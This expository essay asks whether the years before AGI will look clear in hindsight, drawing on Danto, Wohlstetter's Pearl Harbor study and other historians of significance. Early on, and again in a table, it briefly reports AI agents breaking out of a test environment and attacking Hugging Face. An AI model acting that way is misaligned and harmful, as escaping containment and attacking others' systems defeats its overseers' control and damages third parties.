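# Whether the Years Before AGI Will Look Clear in Hindsight, and How Historians Judge Which Events Mattered

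## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. There is no agreed test for whether it has arrived, and the people who build AI systems disagree with their critics, and with one another, about whether the transition to it has already begun. This disagreement is part of a more general problem in the study of history. People living through a large technological change judge its events without knowing what will follow. Later observers, who know the outcome, often find the pattern obvious. Whether the years before AGI will look clear in hindsight therefore depends partly on AI and partly on how hindsight works.

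Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, says the transition is under way. In June 2025 he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". "Takeoff" is the field's word for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He went further on a podcast in July 2026, saying "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, 2026).

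People use the word "singularity" for different things. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who helped popularise it with a 2005 book, meant an unmistakable break, after which machine intelligence overtakes humanity and nobody can predict the course of technology. Altman means a gradual change that starts while people are still in control and daily life still seems normal. Earlier that July, agents running on OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Elon Musk also announced the singularity, in reply to a post about recent advances that included the attack. Brian Jackson, a research director at the firm Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the incident did not prove a singularity was under way. In a singularity, he said, the AI would set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas these agents were pursuing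 a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could shut them down. The two sides could agree on every fact of the incident and still disagree about whether to call it evidence of a singularity.

Closing Google's developer conference in May 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said that when we look back at this time we will realise that we were "standing in the foothills of the singularity", in the wording that Reece (2026), a blogger, posted the next day. The line was deliberate, and Hassabis told the news site Semafor that "we debated it back and forth". He explained it later that week at Stanford, in a conversation that McDowell (2026) published with a transcript. He imagined people looking back about ten years from now, and by the singularity he meant the era around the arrival of AGI, which he expected in about 2030.

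Hassabis is predicting how people will later judge 2026. Nobody can check his prediction until about 2036, and the check would show what people have come to believe about 2026 rather than what anyone could have known at the time. The prediction could come true for poor reasons, if people who have an AGI see more order in the preceding years than there was. Hassabis does have evidence from the present, chiefly that AI agents have begun to do useful work, and by July he was writing in the present tense that this moment is the foothills, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*.

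Altman's essay also predicts how this period will look in hindsight. Exponential progress, he wrote, "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". He expects people to look back in a few decades on gradual changes that added up to something big, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they will see a clear starting point.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the newsletter AI Snake Oil, argue that people can meaningfully call a system AGI only in retrospect. They reason that AGI matters because of its presumed effects on the world, which nobody knows on the day a system is released.

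### Why definitions of AGI differ

In the 2024 Scientific American article *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces the popularity of the term "AGI" to the late 1990s and early 2000s, when some researchers thought that their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess and wanted to return to broadly capable machines. Their goal was breadth, but they had no way to measure it, and people have since chosen different things to measure.

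OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Narayanan and Kapoor object that this describes the state of the world at least as much as it describes a machine. Whether an AI can outdo a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients, which no laboratory test of the system can settle. Other researchers focus on what goes on inside the system, such as whether it understands causes or plans as people do, but outsiders find this very hard to observe. Most definitions in use are based on behaviour. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale from "Emerging" to "Superhuman" AGI based on what a system can do, and they placed the chatbots of the time at the lowest level. They did not specify which tasks should count. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that any fixed list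 of tasks also encourages developers to build systems that do well on that list.

Hassabis sets a high bar for AGI. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, describes his "Einstein test", which a system passes if it can derive what Einstein published in 1905 from only the scientific knowledge people had before 1901. Even by that standard, Hassabis has shortened his forecast from 5–10 years to 3–5 at the start of 2026, and to 2–3 in October. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, in machines or in people.

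People who define AGI differently can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. The label "the pre-AGI period" is also provisional, because it is accurate only if AGI arrives, and people with different definitions will date the period's end to different years.

### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

A signal here is an event or trend that indicates the later outcome, and noise is everything else that happened in the same period, however important it seemed. Roberta Wohlstetter, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, was the first to apply these ideas from information theory to the intelligence failure at Pearl Harbor, according to The New York Review of Books. In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) asked how the Japanese attack on Hawaii on 7 December 1941 could surprise a government that was reading Japan's secret codes. She did not think the government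 had lacked information. "Never before have we had so complete an intelligence picture of the enemy," she wrote, as quoted in The New York Sun's *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94, Defense Analyst*.

Some of the warnings were specific. In March 1941 two American air commanders in Hawaii wrote that a fast Japanese raiding force might reach the islands without prior warning from intelligence, as Blum and Paté-Cornell recount in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018). Talks between the two countries broke down on 24 November. After 26 November American listening stations could no longer identify any radio traffic from Japan's aircraft carriers, and on 2 December they intercepted orders telling Japanese diplomatic posts to destroy their codes. Northridge's *Pearl Harbor*, a CIA article released in 1993, describes a university professor who told an audience on the evening of 5 December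 that Japan would probably attack that weekend and would almost certainly raid Hawaii as a diversion. He had no access to secrets and had worked this out from the newspapers.

These items reached Washington mixed with many others. History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* summarises her findings that some intelligence pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, and that earlier false alarms had made the country less watchful. An Army analysis of July 1941 listed five places Japan might try to seize, from Manila Bay to the Kuriles, but left out Hawaii. A naval cable of 26 November placed the carriers in home waters. On the weekend of the professor's lecture, diplomats, officers and journalists at a public colloquium on "Peace in the Pacific" agreed that the United States had little or no prospect of a war there.

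Some of this noise was accurate. Japan attacked the Philippines within hours of the raid on Hawaii, so reports that pointed there were good signals of a Pacific war and noise only for someone asking about Hawaii. Whether a report counts as signal or noise can therefore depend on the outcome in question.

The radio silence is the best example of how evidence becomes easier to sort afterwards. At the time, analysts who heard nothing from the carriers sent reports such as "No indications of any movement any Fleet units", and readers could take that to mean that the ships had stayed at home. Blum and Paté-Cornell rebuilt the problem with Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of each possibility by how well it predicts the evidence. They assigned each possible position of the fleet a probability that working American stations would hear nothing:

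| Position of the carriers | Probability of radio silence |
|---|---|
| Japanese home waters | 0.8 |
| Open Pacific, out of range of targets | 0.8 |
| Near Oahu (Pearl Harbor) | 0.5 |
| Near the Japanese-held Mandate islands | 0.2 |

On these figures, silence was four times as likely from a fleet in home waters as from one in the Mandate islands. It was equally likely from a fleet in port and one crossing the empty ocean. But each further half-day of silence left less reason to believe that the ships were still at home, because the model moves the fleet in twelve-hour steps and gives a fleet with urgent orders only a 5% chance of staying put at each step.

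That is a useful way to reason, but Blum and Paté-Cornell had an advantage over the analysts of 1941. They chose the probabilities more than seventy years later, though largely from documents of the time. They also assumed in their model that an attack would come somewhere, so an alert could be premature but never simply wrong. Nobody in Washington could be sure of an attack before 7 December. Afterwards everyone knew that it had come and where the fleet had been, so the silence could only mean stealth.

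People also forget the noise that surrounded an event. Wohlstetter (1965), in *Cuba and Pearl Harbor*, found the mood of the weeks around the Cuban missile crisis, less than three years earlier, almost as hard to recall as that of late 1941. Hindsight bias is the related tendency to think that a known outcome was more foreseeable than it was. The economist Thomas Schelling described the difficulty for people living through events in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, which SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) quotes. He wrote that people fail to rise to the occasion until they are sure that it is the occasion, and that real life, unlike the movies, has no background music to announce the climax.

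Northridge called Wohlstetter's book the most valuable single one on the subject, but he emphasized a different cause. He thought Americans failed to foresee the raid largely because they believed that the Japanese made poor pilots and could copy but not invent, although foreign observers in China had seen a competent Japanese army and air force in action. If he is right, better filtering of the evidence would have helped only to a limited extent, because analysts had already decided what they were prepared to believe.

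### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Pearl Harbor is an easy case in one respect. By 8 December nobody doubted that the attack had happened, and everyone could sort the earlier evidence against the same outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor say much the same of the atomic bomb, whose builders could be in no doubt when they had reached their goal. AGI may offer no such moment, and so it helps to ask separately:

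- Can people recognise a transition from inside it?
- Can they pick out the events in it that later historians will call significant, usually because of what followed from them or what they reveal?
- What makes the period readable later?

These questions can have different answers, as they did in 1941. Ten days before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Navy's War Plans Division saw a need to warn of a carrier strike somewhere in the Pacific. Its analysts had recognised the crisis but could not tell which of the reports they had received mattered most. How readable the events were later depended on whether documents survived and were released. According to RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019), the Pentagon at first classified Wohlstetter's manuscript on the attack, and for a time she could not read her own research.

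When Altman says that we are in the singularity, he answers only the question about recognition. He could be right about that and wrong about which model, paper or accident of these years will matter to historians. Hassabis made the other kind of judgement at Stanford, when he said that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was "looking back now, maybe the start of the modern AI era". No spectator of the match could have known that this description was true, because it depends on what happened in the following decade. The philosopher Arthur Danto analysed how historical language describes events in terms of what came later.

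### Base rate, precision and recall

Given a list of events and a later verdict on each, one can score how well an observer picked out the significant ones. In an invented example, a year contains 1,000 events, and historians eventually judge 10 of them significant. The base rate, the share of all events judged significant, is 1%. An observer living through that year flags 50 events as significant, including 5 of those 10.

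| | Proved significant | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 945 | 950 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged events that later proved significant, which is here 5 out of 50, or 10%. Recall is the share of significant events that the observer flagged, which is here 5 out of 10, or 50%.

Whether this is a good performance depends on the comparison. Someone who flagged 50 events at random would catch an average of 0.5 significant events, so the observer did ten times better than chance, but nine out of ten of the observer's flags were still wrong. The percentage of correct calls is a poor guide when significant events are this rare. The observer classified 950 of the 1,000 events correctly, or 95%, but someone who flagged nothing would have scored 99%.

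An observer can usually raise recall by accepting lower precision. Suppose she flags 200 events and catches 9 of the 10 that mattered. Recall rises to 90% and precision falls to 4.5%. The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which is how Blum and Paté-Cornell frame the decision to issue a warning. A missed attack could cripple the fleet, while sending the ships to sea at every alarm would reduce their training.

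Looking back tends to hide one of the two numbers. A historian who starts from the 10 events that mattered will find that the observer noticed half of them, but may never come across the 45 false alarms. The professor of 5 December enters the story this way, as a hit. To learn whether a careful newspaper reader could have foreseen the raid, we would also need to know how many lecturers that autumn forecast attacks that never came. Judging announcements about AI requires the same count of hits and false alarms. In 1970, for example, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon be developed that could read Shakespeare and grease a car.

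## The argument that significance depends on later events

Nobody can work out an observer's precision or recall until historians have judged the events. In his 1962 article "Narrative sentences", the philosopher Arthur Danto argued that this wait is unavoidable for many of the statements historians care about most, however much the observer knows. Philosophers of history still start from his argument, including those who think others have read too much into it.

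### What the Ideal Chronicler can record

Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who sees every event as it happens, including what goes on in people's minds, and immediately writes it all down, but who does not know the future.

In May 1618 Bohemian noblemen met representatives of the Holy Roman Emperor in Prague to discuss their grievances. The discussion became heated and the noblemen threw the representatives out of a window, according to the University of Oxford's *Battle of White Mountain (8 November 1620)*. The Chronicler can record the quarrel, the fall and every man's motives, but she cannot write "the Thirty Years War begins", because nobody in 1618 could know that the war would last until 1648.

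Danto called statements of this kind narrative sentences. They refer to at least two events at different times but describe only the earlier one. Chiel van den Akker's *Knowledge and Narrative* (2025) illustrates the idea with a gardener called Jones. Someone watching Jones can confirm that he is planting a rose, but not that he is planting a prize-winning rose, because the competition has not taken place yet. Once the rose has won, it becomes true that he planted a prize-winning rose, although nothing about the planting has changed.

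Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. The Chronicler records only what someone could know at the time.
2. A narrative sentence about an event is true only if a later event also happens.
3. At the time of the earlier event, nobody knows that the later one will happen.
4. The Chronicler therefore cannot write narrative sentences about events as they occur.
5. Historians need narrative sentences to explain why events mattered.
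6. A perfect record of the present, made at the time, would therefore fall short of a history of it.

The class of narrative sentences is very wide, which supports the fifth step even though a historian could presumably avoid phrases like "the Thirty Years War began". Haddock (2008), in *Danto's Dialectic*, gives the example that Margaret Thatcher's decision to withdraw a warship from the South Atlantic precipitated Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands. On Danto's account, the class includes every statement about causes, even the statement that striking a match caused it to light. It also includes statements that one thing anticipated or gave rise to another. Without any of these sentences, historians could list events in order but could not connect them.

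Historians who couldn't refer to later events would struggle to justify their choice of which events to include. Danto's example was Frederick, the Elector Palatine, who accepted the crown of Bohemia early in the Thirty Years' War. Danto's Ideal Chronicler, who records everything as it happens but doesn't know the future, can describe Frederick's ambitions, his negotiations with France and England, and his attempts to raise money. But historians write about Frederick largely because his actions affected the course of the war in ways he neither intended nor could have known.

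Haddock rightly objects that the Chronicler keeps writing, so by the end of 1648 her record contains both the quarrel in Prague and the end of the war, and a historian could connect the two entries. Only the most recent entries lack a record of what followed. The objection weakens the case against the record as a source for the seventeenth century, but it doesn't help contemporaries, because the events they are trying to judge are always the most recent ones.

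### Unsettled outcomes and missing concepts

In *What did Danto show?*, the philosopher Robert Northcott (2026) distinguishes two reasons why even a fully informed observer can miss what an event means.

One reason an event's significance can depend on later events is that its outcome is not yet settled. Suppose a population of animals splits in two. The smaller group may or may not become a new species, and no one can tell until many generations have passed. Daniel Dennett wrote of speciation, in a passage Northcott quotes, that "you can't tell that it is occurring at the time it occurs". Examining the animals more closely would not help, because on the day of the split there is no fact yet about whether it began a new species. Northcott calls this metaphysical indeterminacy.

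The other is conceptual innovation, the later invention of a concept that people need to describe the event properly. In 1831 Charles Darwin visited Cwm Idwal, a valley in north Wales, with the geologist Adam Sedgwick, who wanted to find fossils. They examined the rocks for many hours, but neither noticed the scored rock faces, the perched boulders or the moraines, the ridges of debris that a glacier leaves behind. The glacier had shaped the valley long before their visit, but they did not think of what they saw as evidence of ice. Darwin published on the valley's glacial features in 1842, and he later wrote that a house burnt down by fire did not tell its story more plainly. Similarly, astronomers took photographs that included a black hole before anyone had the concept of one.

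The distinction matters for how harshly we judge people in the past. A biologist who fails to recognise a speciation event on the day it happens has made no mistake and can only wait, whereas Darwin and Sedgwick could have understood the valley that same afternoon with the right idea.

Northcott puts the Thirty Years War under both headings, but it fits better under unsettled outcomes alone, because people at the time evidently had the concept of a thirty-year war but did not know whether they were in one. Before Frederick's election in November 1619, the Elector of Cologne warned of a "20-, 30- and 40-year war" in a letter that HistoryNet quotes.

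### Mink and Roth on redescribing the past

Danto wrote only about unsettled outcomes. Louis Mink, another philosopher of history, argued in 1968 that conceptual change was just as strong a reason for thinking that historical knowledge of an event is possible only later. He also noted that some descriptions depend on techniques invented later. His example was "Richard II died of a coronary embolism", which nobody could have established at the time.

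Mink's remarks on prediction are more useful for judging contemporaries. He wrote that we may be able to predict that a famine will cause migration, but not how many people will leave, when, or where they will go. An event can be predictable under one description but not another, so anyone asking whether people could have foreseen it needs to specify the description. In July 1941, Army analysts saw the danger of a Japanese offensive and listed places Japan might try to seize, but they left out Hawaii.

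Mink also thought that people tell stories about their lives but do not live them as stories. He held that we find decisive battles or seminal ideas only when we look back. Alasdair MacIntyre and David Carr disagreed. They argued that people already think of themselves as part of a story while they act, and Carr wrote that we constantly try to see our own actions as a storyteller would. Altman and Hassabis do something like this when they describe how people will look back on the present. Van den Akker sides with Mink, arguing that nobody can understand an action through consequences that have not yet happened. MacIntyre and Carr seem right about how people think, but someone who imagines being remembered for starting an era knows no more than anyone else about whether the era will follow.

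Paul Roth draws a much more radical conclusion in *The Philosophical Structure of Historical Explanation* (2020). He argues that there is no single fixed past for historians to uncover, a position he calls irrealism. He builds on the philosopher Ian Hacking, who studied how new categories of people and behaviour come into use. During the nineteenth century, officials began to count and classify suicides, and people came to regard any suicide as a type of insanity. Roth holds that when we apply this medical category to an earlier death, we change what the person did as well as what we think about it. He reasons that an action is always an action under some description, and that communities make these descriptions.

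William Dray held the opposite view, which Roth reports but rejects. Dray thought that the pattern in a historian's narrative is a fact the historian discovers, and that facts can exist before anyone knows them. Van den Akker is closer to Dray. He thinks that Mink and Roth "have a point, but they make too much of it". A later description does not change what witnesses could have seen. The Thirty Years War could not have lasted thirty years unless a war had started, and somebody could have observed it starting.

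All of these philosophers agree that contemporaries lack the later description, so we can accept that point without settling their dispute. The dispute does affect how we interpret hindsight. If people in 2050 find the pattern of the 2020s obvious, Dray's view implies that the pattern was there in the 2020s and people missed it. On Roth's view, the pattern comes partly from the concepts of 2050, so people in the 2020s may not have missed anything. Each view probably fits some cases.

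The moraines in Cwm Idwal existed regardless of what anyone called them, which supports Dray's view. Human categories are a better case for Roth, because people, unlike microbes, respond to how others classify them, as Hacking pointed out.

Roth also gives an example from his own field that works whether or not the past is fixed. Philosophers usually date the modern debate about historical explanation to a 1942 article by Carl Hempel. Roth looked for signs of its early influence, including citations, and found little. As far as he can tell, the article did not become canonical for at least a dozen years. Even a philosopher who read everything published in 1942 and admired the article could not have known that it had started a debate, because that depended on other people's replies.

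### Does the argument matter in practice?

Northcott agrees with Danto that narrative sentences can't be written until the later events they refer to have happened, but he denies that this makes history different from science or matters much in practice.

Northcott's examples only partly support his claim about science. Speciation and the glacial valley come from evolutionary biology and geology, which themselves study the past, and he accepts that Danto's argument extends to historical sciences. The black hole photographs come from outside those sciences, but they illustrate a missing concept rather than an unsettled outcome. His general reason for expecting the problem everywhere also concerns concepts. He argues that most fields have no single master theory and use many concepts, so they are likely to lack some that they need. He makes a good case that conceptual innovation affects all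 of science, but a weaker case that unsettled outcomes do.

On the argument's practical importance, Northcott starts from the normal case, in which learning more about present conditions improves our chance of explaining an event. In Danto's cases, learning more doesn't help at all, because even a perfect inquiry in 1618 could not have established that the quarrel in Prague had started a thirty-year war. But Northcott thinks everyone already knows this. People understand that they must wait for unsettled matters to be resolved, and that new concepts may overturn current explanations. Neither is a reason to stop investigating, since investigation is usually how people arrive at new concepts.

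This is sound advice for a researcher wondering whether to carry on, but it is less convincing as a claim about what everyone knows. In *Predicting history*, Risi, Sharma, Watts and colleagues (2019) point out that anyone who calls a current event historic is in effect predicting what future historians will think. Their simple web search found more than 100 uses of "historic moment" a month. If the speakers all understood that they were making forecasts, we might expect more of them to say how confident they were.

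Some people have to act before they can know how significant an event is. Archivists with limited space must decide which documents to keep, and officials must decide which warnings to pass on. It helps them to know why the significance is unclear. If it depends on an outcome that hasn't happened yet, they might keep more than seems necessary. If they lack a concept they need to recognize it, a fresh reader might already be able to see something in the material.

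Northcott's zero also applies only to explanation. He sets prediction aside because it is not usually a historian's goal. More information in 1618 could not have explained a thirty-year war that had not yet happened, but it could have improved an estimate of how long the fighting would last.

### Forecasts the Chronicler could make

The Chronicler could add probabilities to her record without contradicting Danto's argument. She could write that fighting has broken out and that she gives it a one in ten chance of lasting thirty years. The argument shows that she cannot be certain, but not that she must judge badly.

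The Elector of Cologne came close to making such a forecast. He wrote that if the Bohemians chose a rival king, people would have to prepare for twenty to forty years of war, because Spain and the House of Austria would sooner risk everything they possessed than give up Bohemia. He deserves some credit for stating a condition, a reason and a range that included the war's actual length, but the range was wide, and we know of his letter because the war turned out to be long. As with the professor who lectured two days before Pearl Harbor, we would need to know how many similar warnings came to nothing to judge his forecast. The Elector also tied the long war to the choice of a king, whereas historians date its start to the events in Prague the year before.

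Danto tried to rule out all historical knowledge of the future with two arguments, which Haddock examines. The first is that statements about the future are not yet true or false, so nobody can know them. Haddock replies that this depends on a controversial view of tense. The claim that Argentina invades the Falkland Islands at some time after 10 December 1980 uses a date instead of a tense, and it may have been true all along. Danto's second argument is that if we knew what future historians would say about us, we could act differently and prove them wrong. Haddock accepts a version of this, but only for events in our power. A company could easily falsify a forecast of its own release date, but it has much less power over whether anyone builds AGI this century.

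Even if both of Danto's arguments worked, they would rule out knowledge of significance but not reasonable estimates of it. Estimates and knowledge rest on different evidence, as van den Akker shows with the fate of Danto's own book, *Analytical Philosophy of History*. A reader in 1965 could have called it an instant classic based on its reception that year. Its reissue in 1985 provided evidence, unavailable in 1965, that it had become a classic. The 1965 reader's forecast could have been reasonable and still wrong.

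Forecasting an event's significance is harder than forecasting an outcome such as the length of a war. Haddock reconstructs Danto as holding that an event is historically significant when it is related to a later event that interests historians, and their interest can fade. The forecaster therefore has to predict both what will follow and what people will care about. Risi and colleagues give the example of the storming of the Bastille on 14 July 1789. An observer would have had to foresee the French Revolution and the change it brought to ideas about sovereignty to grasp the event's full significance that day.

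Yet Risi and colleagues also note that within days people saw the storming of the Bastille as a legitimate act of popular revolution, and that its implications might already have seemed historic. People immediately hailed the moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall as historic, and still do. The researchers then used American diplomatic cables to test statistically how often contemporaries judge significance correctly.

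### Which sentences about 2026 have to wait

"Pre-AGI period" is a narrative description, because it identifies the present years by an event that has not happened. Historians similarly describe Norse voyages to North America as "pre-Columbian", an example that Roth discusses. The description is true, but no Norse sailor could have used it, because none knew that Columbus was coming. People in 2026 are in a slightly better position. They have a concept of AGI, or several competing ones, and many expect it to arrive, so they can use the label as a forecast, although it sounds like a description.

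The table applies Danto's distinction to some sentences about 2026.

| Sentence | Can someone assert it in 2026? | What its truth depends on |
|---|---|---|
| In July, agents running on OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face. | Yes | Only what happened in July |
| Hassabis expects AGI in about 2030. | Yes | Only what he now believes |
| Several companies are trying to build AGI. | Yes | Only what they are doing now |
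| AGI will probably arrive by 2035. | Yes, as a forecast | How well present evidence supports it |
| 2026 falls in the pre-AGI period. | Not yet | AGI arriving after 2026 |
| Hassabis correctly predicted when AGI would arrive. | Not yet | AGI arriving in about 2030 |
| The July attack was the first of many like it. | Not yet | Many similar attacks following |

The sentence about companies refers to a future goal, but it can be true before anyone reaches that goal. Danto used the term "project-verb" for a verb that describes what someone is doing in terms of what they hope to achieve. Jones can be planting a rose that never comes up, and an author can be writing a book she never finishes. Likewise, it will still be true that in 2026 companies were trying to build AGI, even if all of them fail.

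"Several companies are building AGI" is more doubtful. We say that an author is writing a book because we know that her method can produce one. The companies and their critics dispute whether current methods can produce AGI. A critic who thinks these methods can't would say that the companies are trying to build AGI but are building something else.

The label "pre-AGI" will be wrong for 2026 if AGI never arrives, or if later observers decide that a system released by 2026 was already AGI. If people can recognise AGI only in retrospect, as Narayanan and Kapoor think, even the statement "AGI does not exist yet" is provisional. But someone who defines AGI by performance on a fixed set of tests could check that statement today.

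Both problems arise because outcomes are unsettled, and time may resolve them. New concepts are harder to allow for, because nobody can list the sentences that need a concept we do not yet have. Historians may eventually name these years after something other than AGI, much as writers named the Industrial Revolution only after it was well under way. People in 2026 could then have correctly expected a great change but given it the wrong name.

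Altman's claim that "the takeoff has started" is also a narrative sentence, because a takeoff has started only if a rapid rise follows. Hassabis's "foothills" works the same way, because hills are foothills only if there are mountains beyond them. Each remark combines a claim that AI is improving quickly now with a forecast that much larger changes will follow. People can already check the first against measurements of what AI systems do. The forecast needs its own evidence and a probability, and Danto's argument is not a reason to withhold either.

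## How historians choose, and which records they can choose from

An event's significance depends partly on what interests later historians. Historians do not agree on how to choose significant events, and some of their methods would lead them to different events from the same year.

### How a past fact becomes a historical fact

At a holiday fair in Stalybridge, in the north of England, in 1850, a mob kicked a gingerbread seller to death after a petty dispute. An eyewitness described the killing in a little-known memoir, but the British historian E. H. Carr had never seen a historian mention it until George Kitson Clark cited it in a series of lectures at Oxford. Carr (1961) wrote in *What is History?* that Kitson Clark had only proposed the killing for the select group of events that count as historical facts.

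Carr thought the result would depend on whether other historians accepted the argument Kitson Clark had used the incident to support. If they did, the incident might appear in footnotes, then in the main text of books, and within twenty or thirty years it could be an established fact about nineteenth-century England. Otherwise, historians would go back to ignoring it.

Carr thought that historians choose which past events matter, not that they invent them. Millions of people have crossed the Rubicon, a small river in Italy, and their crossings are as real as Julius Caesar's, but historians write about his because they have decided that it matters. A review of Carr's book in Reviews in History goes further, arguing that events have no meaning except what historians give them. That is nearly right for the gingerbread seller, since nobody at the fair could have known what Kitson Clark would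 want to show a century later.

An obscure event of 2026 may become significant because it helps answer a question someone asks in 2060, so even a very attentive observer in 2026 will miss some of the events that later matter.

### Choosing whatever led to the present

In *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), the Cambridge historian Herbert Butterfield objected to historians who select from the past whatever resembles or led to the present. He named the habit after the Whigs, the English political party that such historians credited with the growth of liberty. He wrote that it produces "a story which is the ratification if not the glorification of the present" (quoted by the American Historical Association).

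Butterfield's main example was Martin Luther. A historian who values religious liberty notices that some of Luther's ideas resemble modern ones and draws a line from Luther through the Whigs to the present. The historian then forgets that he drew the line and treats it as a chain of causes. To him, Protestants seem to have been fighting for the future and Catholics for the past. Butterfield replied that the modern world came out of the clash between the two, and that both sides might have hated the result. No one knows what would have become of Luther if his movement had not suited the ambitions of German princes.

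In *Three Temporalities* (1990), the sociologist and historian William Sewell criticised the similar mistake of explaining an event by what came after it, as though the future had caused it.

Butterfield's positive advice is harder to follow. The only causal claim he considered safe was that the whole of the past produced the whole of the present, and a historian who stopped there could not leave anything out. He accepted that general histories have to abridge, and suggested choosing what was important to people of the period or influential at the time, which gives more weight to contemporaries' judgements. But in 1944 he wrote that "we are all of us exultant and unrepentant whigs", and in 1949 he declared that the Scientific Revolution outshone everything since the rise of Christianity (Jardine 2003, *Whigs and Stories*). Rupert Hall, a historian of science, later argued that Butterfield's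 rules cannot be followed in that field.

Butterfield's warning is compatible with Danto's argument that historians need to describe events by what followed them. The danger is that historians will choose events only for their relation to a single outcome. If AGI develops from today's large neural networks, it will be easy to write a history of AI in which some researchers were right and everyone else held them back. Such a history would omit the ideas that seemed equally promising at the time, making the years before AGI look clearer than they were.

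### Slow structures, turning points and use

The French historian Fernand Braudel thought that most historians paid too much attention to events of any kind. His book on the Mediterranean in the sixteenth century has three parts, each about changes that happen at a different speed. He begins with the sea, mountains and deserts and the ways of life they impose, such as the seasonal movement of herds between hill and plain. He then covers economies and societies, which change over decades or centuries, and ends with politics, battles and individuals. According to *Lessons of the Longue Durée* (Lee, 2018), Braudel clarified in 1958 that he regarded time as a social construct. Historians choose a time scale, and that choice determines which changes they can see.

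Braudel compared events to fireflies, which disappear almost as soon as they become visible. But in the same passage, which Kazys Varnelis reproduces on his website, he grants that an event can light up a wider historical landscape. An event may therefore be worth studying for what it reveals, even if little followed from it. Critics have objected that Braudel explains events by structures and neglects how people's actions create those structures.

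A historian of the 2020s who followed Braudel might write little about individual AI models and much more about electricity supply, the cost of computing and the organisation of office work. People living through the decade can measure these changes, but they seldom make news because they are slow.

In "On the Concept of Turning Point" (1997), the sociologist Andrew Abbott argued that a turning point needs a fairly steady course before it and a different steady course after it. A sharp change that soon reverses is only a disturbance. Observers therefore can't identify a turning point until the new course has lasted for some time, even if the change itself took a single day.

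People often announce turning points too early. The blog post *Turning points* (2008) recounts that there was talk of a new era when Nguyen Van Thieu took office in South Vietnam in 1967, but the old policies continued and the country kept sliding towards defeat. The post also raises the question of whether the financial crisis then under way was a turning point for the American economy, which nobody could yet answer.

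Waiting, as Abbott requires, improves precision but makes each correct call less useful. Suppose some measure of AI ability has risen by 10 points a year for a decade and then rises by 20. After one year at the higher rate, an observer cannot distinguish a new trend from an unusually good year. After four years, the case for a new trend is much stronger, but anyone who needed to prepare has lost four years. By Abbott's standard, Altman's announcement of a takeoff was premature even if it later proves right.

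In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), the historian David Edgerton argues that histories of technology concentrate on inventions and the dates when they appeared, and neglect what people used. The German army of the Second World War, for example, depended heavily on horses, though it is famous for its tanks and rockets. Corrugated iron, which few historians celebrate, housed many of the world's poor. Edgerton judges a technology's importance by comparing it with what people would otherwise have used, so even a widely used technology made little difference if the alternative was nearly as good.

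By that test, an AI model's release date is a poor guide to its significance, and its user count can also mislead. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could matter less than expected if a search engine would have served most of them almost as well. If the few thousand users of a specialised system had no other way to do the same work, that system could matter more than expected. Contemporaries can count users fairly easily, but both they and later historians find it difficult to estimate what people would have done otherwise.

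### How quickly people gave the Bastille its meaning

Abbott's requirement and Braudel's fireflies both suggest that people living through an important event will be slow to recognise its importance. The storming of the Bastille, a Paris fortress and prison, on 14 July 1789 is a strong counterexample. William Sewell reconstructed the days around it in *Historical events as transformations of structures* (1996), later a chapter of his book *Logics of History*.

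France was already in crisis. The government was nearly bankrupt, bread was scarce, and both the king and the National Assembly claimed authority, he from God and it from the people. Delegates of the commoners had proclaimed the Assembly on 17 June. On 11 July the king dismissed his popular minister Jacques Necker and began to surround Paris with troops. Parisians formed a militia. On the morning of the 14th a crowd took thirty to forty thousand muskets from the Invalides, across the city from the Bastille, and then went to the Bastille for gunpowder. Nearly a hundred attackers died. The crowd found seven prisoners inside, of whom four were forgers and three were insane.

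The Assembly, meeting in Versailles, did not at first regard this as good news. Sewell follows how its members changed their minds:

| Date | What happened | How members of the Assembly saw the assault |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July | News of the assault reached Versailles in the evening. | The minutes called it "disastrous news". |
| 15 July | A delegation went to Paris and found joyful crowds. | Before the visit, members feared that the violence would help the king. |
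| 16 July | The king had ordered troops away, and agreed to recall Necker. | Mounier, a deputy, regretted the violence but said Paris had earned its liberty. |
| 17 July | The king went to Paris and accepted its new government and militia. | The visit looked like a surrender to the people of Paris. |
| 20 July | The Assembly debated a motion against political violence. | Opponents of the motion defended the assault as a legitimate revolution. |
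| 23 July | A Paris crowd murdered two men associated with the old government. | Even a conservative deputy called the assault a national insurrection against despotism. |

Within nine days of the storming of the Bastille, politicians had given it the meaning it still has. They also changed what "revolution" meant. Before July 1789 the word referred to any great change in the affairs of a state, so the king's attempt to crush the Assembly would have counted as one. Afterwards it could mean a rising in which the people rightfully impose a new political order. This conceptual innovation took days, whereas Darwin needed years to recognize that the valley was glacial.

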